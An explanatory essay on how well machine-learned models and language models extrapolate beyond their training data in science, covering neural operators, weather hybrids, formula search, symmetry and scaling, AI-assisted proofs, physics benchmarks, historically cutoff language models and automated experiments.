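In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested changes in grid and changes in detail separately. They first changed only the grid, then kept the grid the same and added finer waves to the data. Only the second test requires extrapolation, but Fourier operators failed both, often by adding fine ripples that were not in the true solution. When the grid and the detail changed together, errors differed little between grids for porous flow, by about a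 factor of two for Burgers' equation and by a factor of ten for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids in general.

The two groups agree on porous flow, at least in average error, but not on the Navier–Stokes equations. Caltech tested operators built to a newer framework, which may explain part of the difference. How people use these networks could matter too. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar warn in *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) that many users do not fully understand the theory and practical limits of Fourier operators, which can lead to incorrect or unreliable use.

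Anandkumar expects that penalising operators for violating the equation on a grid finer than the training data could make them more accurate than those data. But in tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues, operators trained with an equation penalty always did worse than those trained on data alone, and a heavier penalty made the results worse. The group substantially improved results across grids by training on mostly coarse data with a small amount of fine data, which works because the training data then cover more resolutions.

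### New regimes and long runs

Tests in new regimes give mixed results. Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, trained operators on waves moving through a non-uniform material. The Fourier operator's error rose sharply when the starting waves had higher frequencies than any in training. The error of DeepONet, which handles the input function and the output location in separate networks, rose more gradually but was larger overall. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) also describes learned equation solvers as brittle at frequencies that training barely covered, even when their ordinary test errors are very low.

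*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families* (Shikhman, 2026) reports a broader test of 750 models, covering three designs and five equations with 50 training runs of each combination. Each score is the model's worst error under a changed condition divided by its ordinary error, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

| Change after training | Fourier operator | DeepONet | Convolutional operator |
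|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear waves (Schrödinger equation), stronger interaction | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Option prices (Black–Scholes equation), new types of payoff | 6.3 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| Fluid flow (Navier–Stokes), lower viscosity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fluid flow, longer run | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Poisson equation, different grid | 18.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The Fourier operator had the lowest ordinary error on all five equations, so its actual error may still be the smallest in some rows where its score is high. The scores near 1 for lower viscosity are the best result for a new regime. But each model trained on only 128 flow simulations, so its ordinary error may have been large enough to hide any further loss of accuracy. The Poisson row shows that a new grid can hurt accuracy more than a new regime.

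Long runs were difficult for all three designs on fluid flow. A model that forecasts by repeating a short step feeds its own errors into the next one. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and magnifies the existing error by a factor of at most L. Shikhman shows that after m steps

error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)).

If a model adds an error of at most 0.01 at each step and multiplies existing error by at most L, its total error after 100 steps is at most about 0.1 when L is 0.9, 1 when L is 1, and about 1,400 when L is 1.1. Whether a long run stays usable therefore depends more on how much the model shrinks or amplifies existing errors than on the accuracy of a single step.

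Weather networks are prone to this problem because the Earth is round. An ordinary Fourier transform treats the map as a flat rectangle, which causes distortions that build up near the poles. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the natural wave patterns of a sphere. They also made each Fourier layer respect rotation, a property called equivariance:

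F(Ru) = R F(u),

where u is the state of the atmosphere, R is now any rotation of the globe and F is the layer. Rotating the input and then applying the layer gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order. This greatly reduces what the layer has to learn. With 100 wavelengths, it needs 100 filters, compared with 5,050 for a spherical layer without the constraint.

The spherical network stayed stable for a simulated year, or 1,460 six-hour steps, while a comparable flat network lasted 25 days. Computing the year took less than 13 minutes. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), FourCastNet 3 also uses spherical operator layers, and Anandkumar reports that its forecasts are physically realistic up to 60 days ahead.

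Anandkumar regards going from training on six-hour steps to runs of months or years as extrapolation, which is true of the length of the run. But "stable" means only that the simulated weather stays plausible. The atmosphere is chaotic, so no model can predict the weather on a particular day a year ahead. Each step starts from a state much like those in the historical record, so a year-long run does not test how the model handles a warmer climate or a cyclone stronger than any in training.

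Building rotational symmetry into a model lets each training example also stand for all its rotated copies, so a storm pattern learned in one ocean can inform forecasts in another. But the Earth differs from place to place because of its mountains, coasts and axis of spin. Bonev and colleagues therefore give the network learned information about position, which partly breaks the symmetry.

### Adding a network to a conventional model

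A hybrid model combines a physics model with a network that corrects its errors. Suppose the truth is x² and the physics model gives 0.9x². A network trained between −1 and 1 only has to learn the missing 0.1x². At x = 3, the physics model gives 8.1 and the network, continuing in a straight line, adds about 0.5. The total is about 8.6, close to the true value of 9. The idealised network that had to learn all of x² predicted about 5. The hybrid method assumes that the physics model stays mostly right outside the range of the training data and that its errors there resemble its errors within that range.

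Weather forecasters have tested hybrids widely. In their review, Messori and colleagues found some of the largest and most consistent gains in these systems, which work in three ways.

Most of them correct a physics model's output after it has run. One network reduced the rainfall error of a detailed regional model by 13 to 16 percent, equivalent to extending the forecast range by more than a day, and helped most with extreme events. Another reduced errors in wind gusts by 47 percent. During the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing, corrections to ECMWF's forecasts reduced temperature errors by 48 percent and wind speed errors by 29 percent in mountainous terrain.

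Other hybrids feed an AI model's forecasts into a physics model while the physics model runs. In July 2023, heavy rain flooded parts of North China. A regional physics model forecast 400 millimetres of rain with useful accuracy 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of its region, but only 3 days ahead when a global physics model supplied them. The AI model provided the large-scale weather patterns, which such models forecast well, and the regional model's equations produced the intense rain. This approach could help forecast record-breaking storms, though the evidence here comes from a single event.

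A network can also replace a slow part of the physics model to speed it up. In the Korean weather model, a network that imitates the calculation of solar and heat radiation ran up to 2,000 times faster than the original, without making temperature or rain forecasts significantly worse.

Most of these tests cover extremes within the historical range. Messori and colleagues warn that hybrids can still lose accuracy in unusual conditions. They also list physical constraints and training on simulated warmer climates among the largely untested ways to improve predictions of record-breaking weather.

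### Searching for a formula

A formula can extrapolate well because it doesn't flatten out or turn into a straight line at the edge of the data. SINDy, one of the methods that Wyder and colleagues tested on the Lorenz equations, searches for a formula in four steps.

1. The user lists candidate terms, such as x, y, x² and xy.
2. The program estimates from the data how fast each variable changes.
3. It finds the weights on the candidate terms that best reproduce those rates.
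4. It deletes the terms with small weights and fits the rest again, until only a few are left.

The method assumes that the law has few terms and that they are all on the list of candidates. Given clean examples of x² between −1 and 1 and a list of powers of x, it should find x² and predict 9 at x = 3. If the examples come from a sine wave instead, it can only find a polynomial, which soon departs from the wave outside the training range.

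Even a suitable list of terms does not guarantee that SINDy will extrapolate well. The Lorenz equations suit SINDy because they consist of a few simple products, but it still did far worse beyond the training settings than between them. In a chaotic system, small errors in the weights can greatly change the predictions.

A formula search also needs accurate values of the quantity being explained, which is why Vafa and colleagues could recover Newton's law from good estimates of the force but not from a transformer's outputs. A researcher can at least read the resulting formula and notice that a law of gravity without distance in it must be wrong.

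### Structure against scale

Many AI researchers doubt that built-in structure is worth the effort. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. On this view, a large enough network will learn a symmetry from examples, and building it in only gives the network a head start. AlphaFold3 is a strong example, since it dropped much of AlphaFold2's built-in geometry.

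Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested this view by training four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. The networks' errors followed power laws with different exponents. The table shows how much more data or computation each network needs to halve its error, calculated from these exponents.

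| Network | Treatment of rotation | Data to halve the error | Computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | None built in | 9 times | 130 times |
| EGNN | Internal arrows that turn with the molecule | 6 times | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 4 times | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed shapes that turn with the molecule | 2.5 times | 6 times |

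Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the gap between the symmetric and plain networks widened as computation grew, so symmetry improved the exponent rather than only giving a constant-factor advantage. The gap also widened with training time, even though the symmetric networks use graphics chips less efficiently. Neither penalising the plain network for breaking the symmetry nor training it on rotated copies of the molecules improved its exponent for computation.

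The explanation remains open. Bahri and colleagues' theory links the exponent to the number of ways in which the data vary. A molecule with 50 atoms has about 150 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of them, so by that theory removing rotation should barely change the exponent.

Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, made a similar comparison on crystals from OMat24. The error of EquiformerV2, a network with built-in rotational symmetry, fell as n^(−0.24), so halving it would take about 17 times as much data. For a plain transformer the exponent was 0.05, so extra data hardly helped. This evidence is weaker, because the transformer needed about ten times as much computation to reach a useful error, and the group could not train enough versions to establish its scaling.

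Some evidence does favor scale over built-in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite work by Brehmer and colleagues in which plain networks matched symmetric ones when given rotated examples and enough computation. Trikha and colleagues describe EScAIP, which does not strictly enforce rotational symmetry, as the leading model of forces between atoms at the time. The largest networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study had to fit on a single graphics chip, so the trend they found could change at industrial scale. Still, the usual argument that symmetry stops mattering as models grow can no longer be taken for granted, at least for molecules.

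Neither scaling study tests extrapolation, because the test molecules and crystals came from the same collections as the training examples. A network with built-in rotational symmetry can handle a familiar molecule in a new orientation, but the symmetry gives it no information about how hydrogen behaves if it has never trained on hydrogen.

Some developers hope to combine scale with physics by training foundation models on simulations of many different systems and then adapting them to new ones. The strongest evidence that this works would be good predictions for a kind of equation absent from training. Shikhman did not test foundation models but judges that learned equation solvers are still far from that breadth. The closest tests covered here are smaller, such as the one that moved PINNs to a new viscosity. A cosmology study tested whether what a network learns from standard physics helps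 it with physics beyond the standard theory.

### When the built-in knowledge is wrong

Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, pretrained a network on 22,000 simulations of the universe under the standard model of cosmology. The network learned to estimate five properties of each simulated universe from statistics describing how matter clumps, including σ₈, which measures how strongly it clumps. They then fine-tuned the network on simulations that go beyond the standard model, such as ones with massive neutrinos or a modified law of gravity.

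Pretraining usually helped. With the simpler of two statistics, the network needed almost ten times fewer neutrino simulations to reach the same overall error. The gains for modified gravity were similar.

With the second statistic, which is more sensitive to neutrinos, pretraining still reduced the overall error, but the estimates of neutrino mass and σ₈ were worse than those of a network trained from scratch. Massive neutrinos weaken clumping, much as a lower σ₈ does. Because every neutrino had zero mass during pretraining, the network learned to attribute differences in clumping to σ₈ and had to unlearn part of this during fine-tuning. Freezing the pretrained parameters and training only a new final section made the problem worse. The best design included a spare output from the start, which was unused in pretraining and could represent neutrino mass in fine-tuning.

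A built-in equation can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer builds Newton's formula for kinetic energy into a network and trains it on objects slower than 1 percent of light speed. The formula would fit the data almost perfectly, but its predictions would be far too low near light speed. A hybrid model would not fix this, because its network would have almost no error to learn from inside the training range.

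Krishnaraj and colleagues could detect the harm because they knew the neutrino mass in every simulated universe. Astronomers who apply such a network to a real galaxy survey do not know the true value. They can compare the network with one trained from scratch, but if the two disagree, they may not be able to tell from the survey alone which is right.

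## Can language models reach scientific results beyond their training data?

Developers who build physics into a network choose the equation, the symmetry or the list of candidate terms. A large language model can propose these itself because its training text includes textbooks, research papers and computer code. It can also answer with a formula or a short program. The idealised network that learned x² from examples between −1 and 1 could only return a number for each input, and at x = 3 it returned about 5 instead of 9. Given the same data, a language model can write y = x², which gives 9 at x = 3 even though that point lies outside the range of the examples.

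The choice of formula is still an assumption. A sine wave and a five-term polynomial fit the same data between −π and π, and a language model that picks the wrong one will be as wrong at 3π as a network trained on that data would. Its training text teaches it a lot about which formulas suit which situations, but this helps only in those situations. A bigger advantage is that people or software can check a formula, program or proof before anyone relies on it.

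With a reliable check, a model can afford to be wrong nearly every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of producing at least one success. Without a way to check the answers, the five or so right ones would be hard to pick out from nearly 5,000 wrong ones.

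### Checked proofs

Results can be checked most reliably in mathematics, where AI solved problems in 2026 that had been open for decades. In May it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to a newspaper article (Zhang, 2026), Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors on the planetary orbits study, considers the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But the AI also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

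In November, a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeta function equals zero at the negative even numbers and otherwise only at points on one straight line. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros without finding an exception, but infinitely many remained unchecked. According to the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on a blog, the researcher and Claude also formalised the argument "without assumptions".

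Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a proof checker, such as Lean, can process. The checker accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof or whether its training text contains anything similar. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend and that no unproved step remains.

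Whether a language model extrapolates when it proves a new theorem depends on whether one considers the steps of the proof or the theorem itself. Each step may resemble thousands of steps in the training text, so the model may stay close to its training distribution throughout and still reach a result that nobody had proved.

### Proof and measurement

A proof can settle cases that are far from any data. A standard formula for estimating the number of primes below x gives a slight overestimate for every x that anyone has checked. A model fitted to those cases would predict that the formula always overestimates. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that it underestimates infinitely often, and the first underestimate is probably near x = 10³¹⁶.

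Littlewood could do this because the axioms define the prime numbers completely. Nobody has a complete set of axioms for nature. A correct derivation from Newton's laws still gives a kinetic energy that is far too low near light speed, and only measuring a fast object can reveal the problem, not checking the derivation.

The same limit applies to AI's results about the equations of physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) cites a proof by OpenAI that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time, meaning a smooth flow can develop infinite values. Real water cannot do this, because it consists of molecules and the equations stop describing it at that scale. The theorem is a discovery about the equations, and experiments are needed to show how closely any real flow follows them.

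### Physics problems with known rules

Many problems in physics resemble mathematics because the laws are given and the answer follows from them. Language models had seemed weak even at these, scoring around 30 percent on some tests. Ansari and colleagues at Yale had physicists review the answers the tests had marked wrong. The scores in the table are averages over repeated attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The last three columns give the physicists' explanations for the errors they reviewed.

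| Test | Original score | Corrected score | Faulty question or answer key | Faulty grading | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47% | 79% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61% | 87% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 32% | 88% | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| PHYBench | 27% | 90% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13% | 95% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 83% | 92% | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Of the 308 errors, 63 percent came from faulty questions or answer keys, 31 percent from grading and 6 percent from the model. In one grading error on PHYBench, the program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent form √6P/18. On CritPt, the model scored 83 percent under the Yale team's grading before anyone repaired a question, so grading explains most of that gap.

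The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. For four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed faulty questions where the model's answer matched the wrong answer key. They also dropped many flawed questions, so the original and corrected scores cover different sets of questions. But the change is so large that the original scores almost certainly greatly understated what the models can do.

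Some of the remaining mistakes came from using a correct result where its conditions do not hold. In a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed. The rule holds for the fragments' positions at a single moment, but they can land at different times.

Models can also carry out research calculations if the rules are clear. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, challenged AI companies with a problem from a simplified theory of particles. He chose it because researchers knew in principle how to solve it, but the computation seemed out of reach. Physicists calculate collisions in such theories as a series of corrections, called loops, which rapidly become harder to compute. Von Hippel recounts in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that Claude computed a nine-loop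 result within about a month.

Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in theoretical physics to AI agents of the kind that had succeeded on open mathematical conjectures, and the agents fully solved none of them. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), John Sous, a member of the team, says he expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem. He thinks interesting physics starts before the problem is well defined, when researchers meet something confusing and build a model to explain it.

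The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Claude-shaped science* that the connections were often correct but unremarkable until experts in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

### The argument that language models cannot jump

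Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that this gap is structural. He distinguishes deduction, which applies a rule to a case to get a result, from induction, which infers a rule from many cases and results, and abduction, which invents a case or a new rule to explain a surprising result. Zahavy holds that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot do the abduction that founds a new theory. He accepts, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, that they can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with a set of symptoms.

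Zahavy's main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate at the time, and its one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, could be explained by an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein could not have reached the theory by deduction alone either, because deduction needs premises to start from. He found a central premise by imagining that a person in a lift accelerating through empty space would feel exactly what a person feels in a lift standing on Earth. Zahavy concludes that machines will need something like this physical imagination, which they might gain by acting in simulated worlds and observing the effects.

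The argument about missing errors is weaker than it looks, because a language model can search for contradictions between theories even when small prediction errors give it little to learn from during training. Zahavy concedes that it could probably notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light, and could derive general relativity from Einstein's premises. The remaining claim is about the step from noticing a conflict to choosing new premises, and it is much narrower than the paper's title suggests.

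Several replies question whether that step requires a body. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) accepts that physical experience has historically helped scientists but denies that a reasoner must have a body to form new hypotheses. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, cite Max Planck, who in 1900 explained the light from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in packets of size hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. No physical sensation suggests this assumption. But Planck did have precise measurements to explain, so the example counters the claim that a body is needed without showing what a model could do with little data.

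Balani and Panda do not think current models can make such leaps either. They argue that a system revises its ideas only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, and that a language model with fixed parameters faces none. Their argument is theoretical, and it is unclear why the consequences have to be physical, since an agent whose proof fails a check has to try another approach even though its parameters stay the same.

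*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the leap into four steps and tests the first two, in which a model must reject its usual answer because the stated constraints rule it out, then find a correct one. Several of the 14 models did this on a set of 259 problems. But the problems stated the constraints, whereas Einstein had to work them out himself.

### Models that know nothing after 1900 or 1930

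In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a language model only on text from before 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity. Other researchers have since trained models with similar cutoffs. The design is attractive because the right answer is known and the training text should not contain it.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one version, lists the further stages. The model trained on more physics texts, then on physics questions, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards better answers. In this last stage it had to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict 19th-century physics. (In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of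 a metal, but only if its frequency is high enough, however bright it is.)

Zhang reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop this further and mostly failed, often imitating the style of old texts without connecting the phenomena. Hla had also given it Einstein's lift thought experiment. The test was easier than the one Einstein faced because someone who knew the later physics had chosen which observations to explain.

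*Introducing talkie*, a 2026 report by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, describes a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and computation, to compare the effects of the two kinds of text. They measured the probability that the pre-1931 model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, this probability fell for events after the cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

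The main difficulty is that later knowledge leaks into the training data. Old documents often carry wrong dates, and modern introductions or notes can slip in with scanned books. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so Hla trained another on filtered text. AI Beat (2026) reports that the 1930 model contains some information about the Second World War, and Zhang mentions that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. If only 0.01 percent of its training text were misdated, that would be 26 million tokens, or roughly 200 books.

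A success in these tests could therefore come from leakage, and a failure could come from the models' small size. Leading models train on many trillions of tokens, far more than either of these models did, and not enough text from before 1911 survives to match that. The failures so far show that small models with old knowledge do not rediscover modern physics from a few hints, but they are weak evidence about what a much more capable model could do.

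### Discovering a changed law by experiment

Researchers can avoid leakage by changing the law instead of the training text. A simulator might make gravity weaken as 1/r^2.5 instead of 1/r², where r is the distance. A model that relies on memory will then give the wrong law, so finding the right one requires choosing experiments, studying the results and proposing a formula.

The choice of experiments matters. If the force is F₁ at distance r₁ and F₂ at r₂, the exponent is

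ln(F₁/F₂) / ln(r₂/r₁).

With an error of 1 percent in each measurement, measuring at distances of 1 and 2 gives the exponent of a power law to within about 0.02, while measuring at distances of 1 and 10 gives it to within about 0.006. A model that spreads out its measurements therefore needs fewer of them for the same precision.

NewtonBench, a 2025 benchmark, applies this design to altered laws from 12 areas of physics. The best models of the time could recover some of the laws, but their success fell sharply as the systems became more complex, and even slight noise reduced their accuracy. Access to a tool for running code made some of the stronger models worse, because they settled on a formula before exploring enough. Much stronger models have appeared since. The test is still easier than real discovery, because the person who wrote the simulator has already decided which quantities matter.

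Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) study a related skill outside physics, inferring a hidden hypothesis that explains observed behaviour. Their title, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, indicates that they think models notice the clues better than they identify the cause.

### Writing and revising simulators

Many scientific models are simulators, programs that encode a theory of how something works and have a few unknown constants to fit. Scientists usually write these by hand and may consider only one or two theories. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a way to use language models to consider more theories.

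1. A language model receives a description of the problem and the data, and writes several candidate simulators, each with a plausible range for its constants.
2. A computer runs every candidate many times with different constants.
3. A network learns to tell the candidates' outputs apart, which gives an estimate of how strongly the real data favour one candidate over another.
4. Another network estimates which constants fit the real data best.

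The comparison in step 3 uses the Bayes factor,

p(data | simulator A) / p(data | simulator B),

which is how much more probable the data are under one theory than under the other. Suppose the ice-cream seller's records run from 70 to 90 degrees. A language model might write one simulator in which sales keep rising and another in which people stay indoors above 105. The second idea comes from text about how people behave, so the model has supplied knowledge that the records lack. But if both simulators predict the same sales below 90 degrees, the Bayes factor is about 1 and the data can't decide between them. The seller has to wait for a very hot day.

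In *SimAuthor*, Wang, Piao and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly revise simulators. Their system compares simulated signals with real recordings, describes the differences to the model and saves useful code for later versions. The resulting simulators also matched recordings that were not used in the revisions. In a test on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, the simulators substantially improved a classifier's accuracy on out-of-distribution cases. The gain may come partly from better coverage, since a simulator can generate signals that are rare in the recordings.

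*Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website by researchers with grants from the company, sets out a programme for constraining, building and interpreting such models. A simulator is easier to interpret than an ordinary fitted network because a scientist can inspect its code and object to a mechanism that makes no sense. A simulator can also represent an intervention, such as doubling the price on a cool day, if its code describes what causes what.

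### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Anandkumar's objection, that new hypotheses only add to the experiments waiting to be run, applies to all of this work. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, largely agrees about biology and medicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Generating huge numbers of candidates works in mathematics because checking each one takes almost no time or money.

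One reply is that better ideas reduce the number of experiments needed to find one that works. If 10 percent of a system's new protein designs bind their target in laboratory tests, and each design succeeds or fails independently, testing 22 of them gives a 90 percent chance of at least one success. If only one design in 1,000 worked, reaching the same chance would take about 2,300 tests.

Language models can design proteins with the help of specialised programs. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how Claude designed binding proteins by running existing open-source programs, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. The programs were trained on solved protein structures, so the success rate probably depends on how well those structures cover the target. Anthropic is also co-sponsoring a design competition that includes laboratory tests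 of more than 5,000 proteins, which fits Anandkumar's view that designers lack tests.

Another response is to automate the experiments. The News International describes a laboratory at Yale in which Claude controls the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom and collects the data. In one night, it can do work that would take a person a week. Logan Wright, who leads the work, expects such experiments to stay within narrow domains for now. They suit equipment that a computer can control completely. A clinical trial would still take years, because researchers would have to wait for patients' diseases to progress.

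Einstein's case suggests that ideas can be scarce too. He published general relativity four years before astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun, and more experiments would not have produced the theory. Anandkumar's claim is strongest in fields such as drug discovery, where plausible candidates are plentiful and tests are slow. It is weakest in mathematics, which needs no experiments, and in fundamental theory, where one good idea can show researchers which experiment to run.
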